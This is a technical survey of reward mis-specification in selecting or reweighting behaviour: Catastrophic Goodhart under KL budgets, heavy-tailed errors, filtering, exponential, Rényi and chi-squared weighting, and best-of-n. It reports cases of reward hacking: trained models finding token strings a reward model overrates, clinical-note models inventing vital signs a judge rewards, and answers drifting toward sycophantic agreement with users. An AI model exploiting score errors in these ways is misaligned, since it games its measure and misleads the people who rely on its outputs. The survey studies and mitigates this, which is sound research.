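*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how heavy tails affect a language model trained with a KL penalty. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper writes the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a behaviour and X is the error.

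Their first theorem concerns any heavy-tailed score with a finite average. However small the KL budget and however high the target, some distribution within the budget has an average score above the target. The proof constructs one by shifting a little probability into the tail, as in the earlier example of a heavy-tailed hidden cost:

1. Choose a constant c, the gain in score to aim for, and a cutoff t much larger than c.
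2. Scale up the probability of all behaviour scoring above t, evenly, until it totals c/t.
3. Scale down the probability of everything else, evenly, so that it totals 1 − c/t.

Moving a probability of c/t to scores above t raises the average by at least about c. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(U > t)],

where P(U > t) is the original probability of a score above t. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the log of 1/P(U > t) grows more slowly than t does, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

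In the 1/x² example, the average score starts at 2. With c = 100 and t = 100,000, the construction raises it to about 202, with a KL divergence of 0.015 nats from the original distribution. With t = 10,000,000, the average is still about 202, but the divergence is only 0.0002 nats. A cap on the likelihood ratio rules this out, since even with t = 100,000 the construction makes the highest-scoring behaviour ten million times as likely as before.

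A language model can carry out the construction one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives each next token its probability under the target distribution, given the text so far.

If the true value V is light-tailed, its average hardly changes when the KL divergence is close to zero. The average score can therefore grow without limit while the average true value stays where it started, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. This part of their argument doesn't require V and X to be independent.

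The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say that under an ordinary KL penalty, the score and the divergence will more likely grow together, and V may grow with them. They are more worried about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed target. They argue this informally with a toy model, in which a system can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error and how large that error is. Exploiting larger errors takes more divergence, which the system has to offset by exploiting them less often or by letting its ordinary answers return towards their original quality. Once errors make up most of the score, that loss of quality matters less.

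Clipping the score to a fixed range removes the heavy tail, but it can create a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent's real profits are heavy-tailed, and if its rewards are clipped, it has no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

### When the errors are mild

Light-tailed errors can be much less harmful. If V and X are independent in the demonstrations, exponential weighting treats them separately, because

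exp((V + X)/T) = exp(V/T) · exp(X/T).

The true values after reweighting then have the same distribution as if the designer had weighted by V alone at the same temperature. The error X adds to the KL divergence without weakening the selection for V. Suppose V and X are both normal with a standard deviation of 1. At T = 0.5, each rises by 2 on average, so the score rises by 4. The divergence is 4 nats, half of which comes from the error.

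Lowering the temperature T therefore raises V without limit if V has no maximum, as Kwa and colleagues also conclude. The calculation works only if Z is finite at each temperature, which is true for normal errors but not for exponentially distributed errors once T is low enough.

### Ever stricter cutoffs

Heavy-tailed errors also make the filter fail. Kwa and colleagues consider keeping only behaviour that scores above a cutoff, where the score is the sum of the true value and an error. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the cutoff rises, the average true value of what remains returns to its original level. A very high score is almost always due to a large error, so it is almost no evidence of a high true value.

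The table shows this for a standard normal V. The heavy-tailed error exceeds x with probability 1/x², and the other error is standard normal.

| Fraction kept | Average V, heavy-tailed error | Average V, normal error |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 17% | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| 8% | 0.66 | 1.31 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 1.88 |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 2.80 |

With the heavy-tailed error, moderate filtering helps, but keeping only the top 1% is just slightly better than not filtering. A cutoff limits the harm a bad score can do, but it can't make the score informative. Filtering still has an advantage over exponential weighting here, because a designer can keep 17% of the data and get most of the available gain. On a large data set, exponential weighting at any fixed temperature would mostly copy the recording with the biggest error.

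A heavy tail in the score can come from V, so it isn't always harmful. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that picking the best of n answers can keep improving results even with heavy-tailed scores, as long as correct answers dominate the tail.

Light tails also don't guarantee that raising the cutoff keeps improving the true value, V, when the size of the error depends on V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and the errors average zero at every value of V. Errors occur only when V is between −1 and 1, where they are normal and spread more widely than V itself. The very highest scores then all belong to mediocre behaviour with a lucky error, so the average V stops improving as the cutoff rises. The paper puts the limit of that average at 0, but it is actually 1, because behaviour at the top of the mediocre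 range needs a slightly smaller error to clear the cutoff.

### Are real scores heavy-tailed?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, which are trained to score answers as people would. The models had 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Kwa and colleagues used them to score 16,000 short answers from a chat model and two sets of 30,000 random token strings. The scores looked roughly normal, except for the larger model's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous. They also searched directly for strings with very high scores. The highest-scoring string they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, although they don't prove it.

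In later work, Zhang and colleagues agree that scores from open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a small language model, under a KL penalty, to find token sequences that a larger reward model overrates, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than a normal distribution's. The larger reward model's score kept rising, while the score from a second reward model not used in training rose and then fell. These scores came from a model already being optimized, whereas the theorem is about scores in the base distribution. A learner that only reweights recordings of people would seldom encounter such sequences.

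In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues made the tail heavier by raising each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. With a KL penalty, the second model's score again rose and then collapsed. A penalty based on a higher-order Rényi divergence kept it steadier. This change to the scores preserves their order, so a filter would have selected the same answers every time.

Tails also vary from prompt to prompt. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated them separately for 500 prompts and found a wide range. Their scores have a maximum, however, and they call a tail "heavy" when many answers score close to it, which differs from the property in the theorems above. Even so, when they increased the number of candidate answers to 1,024 on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, both best-of-n sampling and an exponentially weighted choice typically reached a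 point after which scores kept rising but accuracy fell.

A score with a maximum can't be heavy-tailed in the theorem's sense, so something else must explain that fall. Most likely, errors and true value depend on each other. Kwa and colleagues suggest the same explanation for an earlier study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in which optimizing against small reward models eventually lowered the true reward.

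### Luck

A score can accurately record an outcome and still mislead when the outcome depended partly on chance. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two slot machines, or arms. Arm one pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and arm two always pays 0.9. Arm two is better on average, but two-thirds of the recorded pulls are of arm one.

The top third of the data by payoff consists entirely of lucky pulls of arm one. Filtering with q = 1/3 therefore produces a policy that always chooses arm one and averages 0.5, less than the 0.63 from plain imitation. Keeping the top two-thirds removes the unlucky pulls and leaves the arms equally represented, which raises the average to 0.70, the highest that any kept fraction achieves.

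Under exponential weighting, arm one's share is

(exp(1/T) + 1) / (exp(1/T) + 1 + exp(0.9/T)).

Arm one's share is more than half at every temperature. It is lowest, at 58%, at about T = 0.46, where the average payoff is 0.67. Lowering T further makes the result worse, because the only payoffs above 0.9 are arm one's wins. Subtracting a baseline, as advantage-weighted regression does, doesn't help, because it lowers every payoff by the same amount.

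This is the same kind of error as in the counterexample with mediocre behaviour. The average reward from pulling arm one equals the arm's value, so luck adds no bias. But only the worse arm's reward varies, so only that arm can benefit from a lucky pull.

Scoring each pull by the arm's expected payoff solves the problem for both rules. Arm one then scores 0.5 and arm two 0.9, so the top third is all arm two, and exponential weighting at T = 0.1 gives arm two about 96% of the weight. Expected payoff is easy to estimate with two arms and thousands of pulls, but a robot has to rely on a learned estimate, which has its own errors. Wang and colleagues warn, for example, that an advantage computed from a few sampled actions can come out too high by chance, which lets poor actions through the filter. They therefore also tested the stricter cutoff, set at the best of the sampled actions.

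### Wrong scores and human players

Carey tested filtering on human demonstrations in three games, each with a score that deliberately differed from the real goal.

| Game | Recordings | Score used for ranking | Real goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Stay up and move forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points without trapping the ball |

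For each game, Carey compared filtered clones with a clone of all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the wrong score. The reinforcement learning agents all scored well but played badly. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the hopping robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between the bumpers.

The filtered clones did better on the real goal than these agents in all three games. They beat the clone trained on all the demonstrations by a clear margin only in Hopper, and only when Carey kept the top 1%. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, they did somewhat worse than that clone.

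The Hopper result is simple to explain, because the recordings with the most forward lean also happened to be better on the real goal. The Video Pinball result is more surprising, because it is the only game where Carey's theorems give the filter a useful guarantee. Small samples may partly explain it. The top 1% of 380 recordings is about four games, and the score itself showed no clear trend as the filter became stricter, so the clones may have failed to learn what the filter selected. Carey points out that the guarantees assume exact knowledge of the demonstration distribution and a perfect clone, and the experiments had neither.

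Carey didn't test exponential weighting, so these results don't favour either rule. They show that it is easier to beat an agent that games its score than to beat plain imitation.

### Finding the errors first

A designer can also try to correct the score before using it. Dandapanthula and colleagues study a case in which experts can label only a few outputs, and a cheap automated judge scores the rest. They assume that training against the judge amounts to exponential weighting. If the experts label a random sample of the base model's outputs, the sample will probably miss any rare kind of output that the judge overrates, and training will then make that kind more common.

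One proposal is to draw the outputs to label from a different distribution, called the envelope. It samples each output in proportion to the highest probability the output could have after exponential weighting by any score within some distance of the judge's. The envelope therefore favours outputs that could become common if the judge is somewhat wrong.

The envelope can require far fewer labels than sampling from the base model. In a simplified setting, K bad outputs share a small probability ε, and the judge overrates all of them. Catching them takes on the order of (K/ε) log K labels when sampling from the base model, and on the order of K log K with the envelope. No sampling method can do substantially better than the envelope.

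They tested the idea on a language model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded notes for recording vital signs, such as blood pressure, even when the model had made them up. Another language model stood in for expert physicians and labelled eight notes, and a third revised the judge's instructions to match the labels. During training, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight notes came from the base model, but fell to 1.0% when they came from the envelope.

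A second experiment used exact exponential weighting. A model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time at first and 37.7% after reweighting at T = 0.25. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the base model's answers left the error rate above 33%, but correcting it with 256 labels from the envelope reduced the error rate to 2.1%.

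A filter that kept half of the probability for each question could have raised the error to at most 6.2%, by the 1/q bound. The error would still have risen, because the judge preferred the wrong answers. Labels from the envelope corrected the score, which neither filtering nor exponential weighting can do.

### How far a learned score can go

Even without a systematic flaw, a score learned from limited data supports only so much selection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much true reward a designer can gain from M comparisons between pairs of answers and a KL budget of D nats. Their answer is that the gain grows roughly as

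√min(log M, D).

The formula combines two limits, both of which assume that true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. First, no policy within the budget can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2D), even with perfect information. Second, the data limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log 2M) above average.

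The gain grows slowly with more data because of the logarithm. If it were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only 40%. The formula also suggests that with 300,000 comparisons, where log M is 12.6, an optimization budget much above 12.6 nats adds nothing and gives the policy more opportunity to exploit errors.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judgment and trained much smaller models on its comparisons. For each small model, they measured the highest true reward that selection could reach before further selection lowered it. With the smallest model and noise-free comparisons, a curve in √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation under best-of-n sampling and 99.1% under exponential weighting. It accounted for at least 94% in every setting they report.

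Best-of-n sampling has the same kind of ratio cap as a filter, so the matching figures are some evidence that the quality of the score limits filtering and exponential weighting in the same way. However, the figures describe only the shapes of the two curves, which could still peak at different heights.

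## Weights that lie between the two

A designer who finds the filter too crude and exponential weighting too risky can look for weights that rise smoothly with the score, but more slowly than an exponential. Exponential weighting gives the highest average score under a limit on the Rényi divergence of order 1, and the filter does so under a limit on infinite order. A limit on some order in between gives a rule in between. The problem is to

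maximize Σ μ(a) w(a) U(a), subject to D_α(π‖μ) ≤ log C.

Zhang and colleagues solve it for every order α above 1. Unless the budget is large enough to put all the probability on the top score, the best ratios are

w(a) ∝ (U(a) − ν)₊^(1/(α − 1)),

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the threshold ν takes whatever value makes the divergence exactly log C.

A short proof uses Hölder's inequality, which limits the average of a product. Write α′ for α/(α − 1). The budget says that the average of w^α over the demonstrations is at most C^(α − 1), so for any ν,

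Σ μ w U − ν ≤ Σ μ w (U − ν)₊

≤ C^(1/α′) · [Σ μ (U − ν)₊^α′]^(1/α′).

The last line doesn't depend on w, so it is an upper bound on the average score of every rule within the budget. The truncated power reaches this bound because it gives no weight to scores below ν, which makes the first line an equality, and its shape makes Hölder's inequality an equality.

At α = 2 the exponent is 1, so the weight rises linearly with the score above the threshold. As α goes to infinity, the exponent goes to 0, every score above the threshold gets the same weight, and the rule becomes the top-fraction filter with q = 1/C. As α approaches 1, the threshold drops towards minus infinity. Setting ν = −T/(α − 1) makes the weight proportional to (1 + (α − 1)U/T)^(1/(α − 1)), which tends to exp(U/T) in this limit.

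The table applies a budget of log 2.5 to the ten demonstrations scored from 1 to 10.

| Score | α → 1 (exponential, T = 1.46) | α = 2 | α = 4 | α → ∞ (top 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.8% | 34.1% | 28.9% | 25% |
| 9 | 25.0% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 25% |
| 8 | 12.6% | 20.0% | 23.0% | 25% |
| 7 | 6.3% | 12.9% | 18.2% | 25% |
| 6 | 3.2% | 5.9% | 3.6% | 0 |
| 5 or less | 3.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average score | 9.00 | 8.71 | 8.59 | 8.50 |
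| Largest ratio | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

The average falls from left to right because the same number of nats is a stricter limit at a higher order.

### A ladder of guarantees

Hölder's inequality also shows what each order guarantees about rare events. If an event has probability p in the demonstrations, its probability after reweighting is at most

(pC)^((α − 1)/α).

For the one-in-a-million disaster and C = 100, the limit is 1% at order 2, 0.1% at order 4 and 0.01% at infinite order, where it matches the filter's guarantee. A KL budget of the same size allows 38%, so most of the improvement comes from moving from KL to order 2.

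The actual increase can be much smaller than the limit. Suppose the scores are normal and the disaster is the top one-millionth of them. With C = 100, the order-2 rule gives the disaster a probability of 0.043%, compared with 4.3% for exponential weighting and 0.01% for the filter. The average score is 2.75 under the order-2 rule, 3.03 under exponential weighting and 2.67 under the filter. The order-2 rule therefore keeps less than a quarter of exponential weighting's score advantage over the filter, but its disaster risk is 99% lower than exponential weighting's.

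For hidden costs in general, the order determines what the designer has to know. The filter's bound needs only the average cost. At order 2, the expected cost is at most

√(C · average of c²),

so the designer needs a limit on the mean square. A cost that exceeds x with probability 1/x² has an infinite mean square, and an order-2 budget then allows unlimited harm, just as a KL budget does. Any order above 2 gives a finite limit for that cost.

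When scores have no maximum, the ratio is unbounded at every finite order, although the weight grows as a power of the score instead of exponentially. An adversary restricted only by the average cost can therefore still do unlimited harm, as under exponential weighting.

### Chi-squared regularization

Order 2 has received the most attention, usually as a penalty instead of a limit. The chi-squared divergence is half the average of (w − 1)² over the demonstrations, and it rises and falls with the Rényi divergence of order 2. If each unit of it costs T points of score, the best ratios are

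w(a) = (U(a) − λ)₊ / T,

where λ makes the ratios average 1. Above the threshold, T more points of score add 1 to the ratio instead of multiplying it by e.

When scores run from 0 to R, the largest ratio is at most 1 + R/T, because a λ below −T would make every ratio greater than 1. Under exponential weighting, the largest ratio can approach exp(R/T) if nearly all the demonstrations score 0. With R = 1 and T = 0.1, the two limits are 11 and about 22,000.

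Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, used this difference to modify direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and its ideal result is an exponentially weighted policy. They replaced log w in DPO's formula with w + log w, which corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. Large ratios then grow about linearly with the score, but small ones still shrink exponentially, so they stay above zero, as the derivation of DPO requires.

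They illustrate the benefit with a model that has four possible answers. In one version, the model gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers have a probability of 0.5% each, and one is worth 1 and the other 0. The fourth answer is also worth 0. The training data happens to contain neither rare answer, and the learned score swaps their values.

At T = 0.1, exponential weighting gives the worthless rare answer 60% of the probability, and the average true value is 0.20. Pure chi-squared weights give that answer 3.5%, and the average is 0.48. With the best temperature for each rule, the average is 0.42 for exponential weighting and 0.49 for chi-squared weights. A top 50% filter also does well, with an average of 0.495, so the example is mainly evidence against exponential weighting.

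### Why the square of the ratio matters

The general result is about regret, or how far a policy's true value falls short of another policy's. Let ε² be the average squared error of the score over the demonstrations, and let S be the average of w² for a given policy. Applying Hölder's inequality at order 2 to the score's error shows that a policy's average score differs from its average true value by at most ε√S.

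The chi-squared penalty covers this possible error. For any T,

ε√S ≤ (T/2) · S + ε²/(2T),

and the first term on the right is the penalty, apart from a constant. The policy that maximizes the penalized score therefore has a regret, compared with any policy whose mean squared ratio is S*, of at most

ε√S* + (T/2) · S* + ε²/(2T).

Choosing T = ε/√S* makes this bound 2ε√S*. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound of this form for a method that only samples from a model and scores the results. They also prove that no method can guarantee a regret below ε√S*/4 when S* is at least 16. For example, with scores between 0 and 1, a typical error of ε = 0.01 and S* = 100, the bound guarantees a regret of at most 0.2, and no method can guarantee less than 0.025.

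The 2024 paper has a similar result for n human comparisons. Its regret bound is proportional to √(S*/n) times factors that depend on the range of rewards and the number of policies considered. The bound holds when rewards are bounded, people's choices follow a standard statistical model of preferences, and the language model can represent the ideal policy. No choice of T gives exponential weighting the same guarantee in every case.

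The filter has the same guarantee, but against a smaller set of policies. A filter that keeps a fraction q has S = 1/q, and no policy with ratios up to 1/q has a higher average score, so the filter's regret compared with any such policy is at most 2ε/√q. The guarantee for chi-squared weights also covers policies that make a few behaviours far more likely, provided that the mean squared ratio stays moderate.

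Chi-squared weights also need fewer draws for rejection sampling, which draws behaviours from μ and accepts each one with probability w divided by the largest ratio. The expected number of draws per accepted behaviour equals the largest ratio. In the example with R = 1 and T = 0.1, this is at most 11 for chi-squared weights and up to 22,000 for exponential weights.

### What a Rényi limit rules out

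The regret bounds for chi-squared regularization assume bounded rewards. Zhang and colleagues allow unbounded scores as long as they are sub-Weibull in the demonstrations. This means that, for some positive θ and K, the probability of a score more than x away from the average is at most 2 exp(−(x/K)^θ). Normal scores satisfy the condition with θ = 2, and a θ below 1 allows heavy tails. For any α above 1, they prove that reweighting can raise the average score by at most an amount proportional to

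(log C + a constant)^(1/θ), plus another constant.

This rules out the unlimited growth in score that makes catastrophic Goodhart possible under a KL budget. But the theorem limits the score without determining how much of any gain is real, and it does not apply to power-law tails such as 1/x². The bound is also loose for small budgets, because its constants allow some gain even when π equals μ.

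A simpler bound is tighter there. At order 2, the average score rises by at most σ√(C − 1), where σ is the standard deviation of the demonstrations' scores. This bound holds whenever σ is finite, and it goes to zero as the budget does.

The training experiments fit the theory. In the search for token sequences that a reward model overrates, the second reward model's score eventually fell with a KL penalty but levelled off with penalties of order 2 and 4. The rewards also had a thinner upper tail with these higher-order penalties, especially at order 4.

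### Clipping

Programmers usually limit the ratio more crudely, by clipping the exponential weights at a cap L. Peng and colleagues do this because very large weights can make the gradients explode. Wang and colleagues cap the weights at 20 in critic regularized regression, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues cap them at 100.

Clipping also restores a linear bound on hidden costs. If v̄ is the average clipped weight over the demonstrations, no ratio exceeds L/v̄, so

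Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ (L/v̄) · Σ μ(a) c(a).

This holds for any distribution of scores. The table shows how the multiplier depends on the temperature for normally distributed advantages with a standard deviation of 1 and L = 20.

| T | Largest ratio | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.26 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.92 |
| → 0 | 2.0 | 0.80 |

With a fixed cap on the raw weights, lowering the temperature T to favor the best demonstrations eventually makes selection weaker. The clipped weights approach a threshold at zero advantage, which half of the actions pass in this case.

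Capping the ratio itself avoids this. The weights are then

w(a) = min(exp((U(a) − ν)/T), C),

with ν chosen so that they average 1. They give the highest average score for a designer who pays T points per nat and also refuses to let any ratio exceed C. Without the cap, the best distribution equalizes U(a) − T log w(a) across behaviours. With it, the behaviours that would go over the cap stop at C, and the rest share what is left. As T falls, this rule becomes the top-fraction filter with q = 1/C instead of a threshold at zero advantage. It therefore offers another smooth path between exponential weighting and the filter, and every rule on the path has the filter's guarantee.

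### Weighting by rank

Smooth weights can also depend on rank alone. Let u be a behaviour's rank as a fraction, so that 0.9 means it scores above 90% of the demonstrations. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n behaviours and keeps the best, gives a behaviour of rank u the ratio

w = n · u^(n − 1),

if there are no ties. The largest ratio is n. The average of log u after selection is −1/n, so the KL divergence is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n.

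This weighting belongs to the power family, with the rank as the score, a threshold of zero and α = n/(n − 1). It is also exponential weighting with log u as the score and a temperature of 1/(n − 1). The ratio has an upper limit because log u is never above zero.

For a fixed set of demonstrations, a designer can calculate the weights without drawing any samples. In the ten-demonstration example, n = 5 gives the top three demonstrations 41%, 26% and 16% of the probability, much like exponential weighting at T = 2. Unlike the exponential weights, these would stay the same if a fault raised the top score from 10 to 20.

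Best-of-n is smoother than a filter with the same cap on the ratio, but it selects less strongly. The filter keeps the top 1/n, which has an average rank of 1 − 1/(2n). Best-of-n has an average rank of 1 − 1/(n + 1), which for large n is about twice as far from the top.

Best-of-n also gets worse at handling errors as n grows, because its mean squared ratio is about n/2. Huang and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems, with 8,192 candidate answers to each. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered a small language model's accuracy by 5.6%, while chi-squared weights at the best temperature raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, the gains were 13.1% for best-of-n and 12.4% for chi-squared weights. They suspect that the advantage of chi-squared weights is hard to see on right-or-wrong tasks. The ideal policy for such a task is a filter that spreads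 its probability over the correct answers in proportion to μ, and its largest ratio is no bigger than its mean squared ratio.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) brings the size of the score back in. The method draws n behaviours and picks one of them at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(U/T). The ratio still cannot exceed n, as with any choice from n fresh draws. As n grows, the result approaches ordinary exponential weighting. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the exponential distribution to the soft version is at most

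(1/n) · sinh²(1/(2T)).

With n = 1,000, this is 0.04 nats at T = 0.2 but 5.5 nats at T = 0.1, so the approximation is known to be good only at moderate temperatures. Where the approximation is poor, the cap has a larger effect.

Aminian and colleagues tested the soft version of best-of-n on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. With a weak reward model, best-of-n got worse at large n, and the soft version reduced this decline.

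Best-of-Poisson, introduced in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, makes the number of draws random. It adds 1 to a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean m, samples that many behaviours and keeps the best. The ratio at rank u is

w = (mu + 1) · exp(m(u − 1)),

which is at most m + 1. When the two have the same average rank, its KL divergence from the demonstrations is at most 0.007 nats more than that of exponential weighting by rank. This makes it a convenient way to sample from a model. For a fixed set of recordings, a designer can apply exponential weights to the ranks directly, and the ratio is then capped too, because ranks stop at 1.

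### One more setting to choose

Most of these compromises have two settings: an order and a budget for the power family, a cap and a temperature for clipping, and a number of draws and a temperature for soft best-of-n. The settings interact, as the clipping table shows, so a designer has to tune them together.

Theory only partly settles how to choose α and T. Zhang and colleagues leave the best choice of α as an open problem. If α is fixed at 2, only T remains to be chosen, but the T that gives the best regret bound depends on the score's error and on the mean squared ratio of the comparison policy. The designer usually knows neither. Huang and colleagues show that a T chosen from the amount of data alone still gives a guarantee against every policy at once, but the bound then grows with S* instead of its square root.

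Best-of-n and best-of-Poisson have only one setting, but they ignore the size of the gaps between scores. They are also easier to tune. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves that, as n or m increases, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once, provided it is bounded and never negative. A designer with true scores for a sample of behaviours can therefore look for a single peak.

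## What head-to-head experiments show

Since 2020, several groups have trained policies with both rules on the same recordings, mostly with simulated robots. Neither rule consistently performs better. The results depend heavily on how much data the filter leaves and on whether the temperature suits the scale of the scores.

### Simple tasks and complicated bodies

In 2020, Wang and colleagues compared three versions of their method, critic regularized regression, on recordings of reinforcement learning agents at different stages of training. The first kept every action with a positive estimated advantage. The second was stricter and kept only actions that beat the best of several sampled alternatives. The third used exponential weights. The table shows some of the scores.

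| Task | Plain cloning | Filter at zero advantage | Stricter filter | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 386 | 860 | 858 | 664 |
| Walker Stand | 386 | 881 | 929 | 797 |
| Cheetah Run | 407 | 453 | 415 | 577 |
| Humanoid Run | 382 | 412 | 226 | 586 |
| Humanoid Corridor | 220 | 484 | 245 | 918 |
| Rodent Two Tap | 325 | 615 | 588 | 543 |

The filters did better on most of the simpler tasks, such as swinging up a pole, and exponential weighting did better on every task with a humanoid body. Over nine general control tasks, the zero-advantage filter averaged 656 and exponential weighting averaged 641. Over seven tasks in which humanoids and rodents moved through an environment, the filter averaged 420 and exponential weighting averaged 610.

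Wang and colleagues suggest that a strict filter works well on a simple task because a few good examples are enough, while exponential weighting copies too many mediocre actions. On Humanoid Run, which is much harder to learn from a few examples, the zero-advantage filter used only 10–12% of the recorded actions, and the stricter one used 2–5%. The stricter filter scored lower than both the zero-advantage filter and plain cloning.

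This explanation counts only against those two cutoffs, neither of which lets the designer choose the kept fraction q. A filter that kept the best 40% of actions might have done well on Humanoid Run, but the comparison didn't include one. The kept fraction can also grow during training. Wang and colleagues found that value estimates tend to become inflated, so inferior recorded actions gradually look better relative to the policy's own actions and start to pass the cutoff.

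The comparison also mixes the two rules. At run time, each trained policy proposed several actions and picked one with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's estimated value. The scores in the filter columns therefore come from filtering followed by exponential weighting.

### Mazes and the scale of the scores

A year later, Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested QFIL, which does fix q. They used D4RL, a public collection of recorded robot data in which a score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. Across twelve locomotion data sets, QFIL averaged 60.0 and exponential weighting 58.4, with QFIL ahead on nine. Cloning only the recordings with the highest returns averaged 55.9, and plain cloning averaged 36.5. Most of the gain over plain cloning therefore came from being selective, and the choice of rule made little difference.

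The difference between the rules was much clearer in the mazes, where a simulated four-legged robot must navigate to a goal and gets a reward only when it arrives. The table gives success rates in percent for a single round of value estimation and cloning and for repeated rounds. It also includes implicit Q-learning (IQL), which weights recorded actions exponentially but estimates their values differently. Brandfonbrener and colleagues took the IQL figures from the paper that introduced the method.

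| Maze data | Exponential, one round | Filter, one round | Exponential, repeated | Filter, repeated | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 75.7 | 91.0 | 61.3 | 96.7 | 87.5 |
| umaze-diverse | 66.0 | 61.7 | 70.0 | 67.7 | 62.2 |
| medium-play | 0.7 | 13.3 | 0.3 | 60.0 | 71.2 |
| medium-diverse | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 61.3 | 71.0 |
| large-play | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 39.6 |
| large-diverse | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 12.7 | 47.5 |

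The filter beat its exponential counterpart by a wide margin on the medium mazes, but IQL, which also uses exponential weights, beat the filter on all the medium and large ones. Exponential weights can therefore work on these mazes, so something else must have contributed to the counterpart's near-zero scores.

Exponential weighting may have scored close to zero on the medium and large mazes because the advantages were too small. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and each step of delay reduces that by 1%, saving a step is worth at most 0.01. The lowest temperature Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried was 0.1, at which an advantage of 0.01 raises an action's weight by only about 10%. Exponential weighting would then be almost the same as plain cloning, which also scored close to zero on those mazes. A filter avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. This explanation works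 only if they left the maze rewards in that form.

Each rule had four settings, and the paper reports the best one for each data set, averaged over three training runs. With only three runs, a gap of two or three points doesn't mean much, but the gap between 60.0 and 0.3 is large enough to take seriously.

Grigsby and Qi examined the problem of scale more directly in 2021. They tried nine exponential variants on three D4RL tasks, varying the temperature and how the advantages were clipped or rescaled. One variant came first on a walking task with a return of 4,509 and last on a hopping task with a return of 26. They concluded that a variant's rank on one task is a poor guide to its rank on another, and used a filter at zero advantage for the rest of their work. They did not report the filter's scores on the same three tasks, so their results support it as the more convenient choice but don't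 show that it performs better.

The results are also more consistent than that conclusion suggests. The three variants that only clipped the advantages ranked in the top five on every task, and the three that normalized them with a running average never ranked above fifth. Most of the changes in ranking between tasks came from the three variants that used PopArt, which rescales the outputs of the value network. Clipping looks like a reasonable default, although this evidence comes from only three tasks.

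### A bound on the filter's improvement

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how much the filter improves on the demonstrators. It covers only the one-round version. With high probability,

(1 − γ) · (J(π̂) − J(μ)) ≥ G − 2ε/√q − 2Q_max · e(qN)/q − [2γA_max/(1 − γ)] · (1 − q + e(qN)).

Here π̂ is the trained network's policy, J is the average total reward, and γ is the per-step discount factor. G is the average rise in estimated value when actions come from the filtered distribution instead of μ. Q_max and A_max are the largest value and the largest advantage of any action.

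Each subtracted term accounts for one source of loss. The term 2ε/√q accounts for errors in the value estimates, where ε is the typical size of those errors. It grows as q shrinks because a strict filter concentrates on fewer actions, whose estimates may all be too high. The next term accounts for imperfect cloning, where e(n) is the error of a clone trained on n examples. The filter keeps only qN of the N examples. If e(n) shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, a filter with q = 0.1 makes the cloning error about 3.2 times as large. The term also divides this error by q, which makes the whole term about 32 times as large. The last term accounts for the new policy reaching situations that the demonstrators seldom reached.

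The trade-off described by the bound appeared in a small synthetic problem run with 50 random seeds. Strict filters came closer to the best policy on average but varied more from run to run, and the best q depended on the size of the data set.

However, the bound guarantees nearly nothing in practice, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is. With γ = 0.99, the value used in the D4RL experiments, the factor 2γ/(1 − γ) is 198. Even if the value estimates and the clone are both perfect, G is at most A_max, while the last term is 198(1 − q) · A_max. The right-hand side can therefore be positive only if the filter discards less than about 0.5% of the data, and the strongest filters in the experiments discarded 95% or more. Brandfonbrener and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is probably much too pessimistic about new situations.

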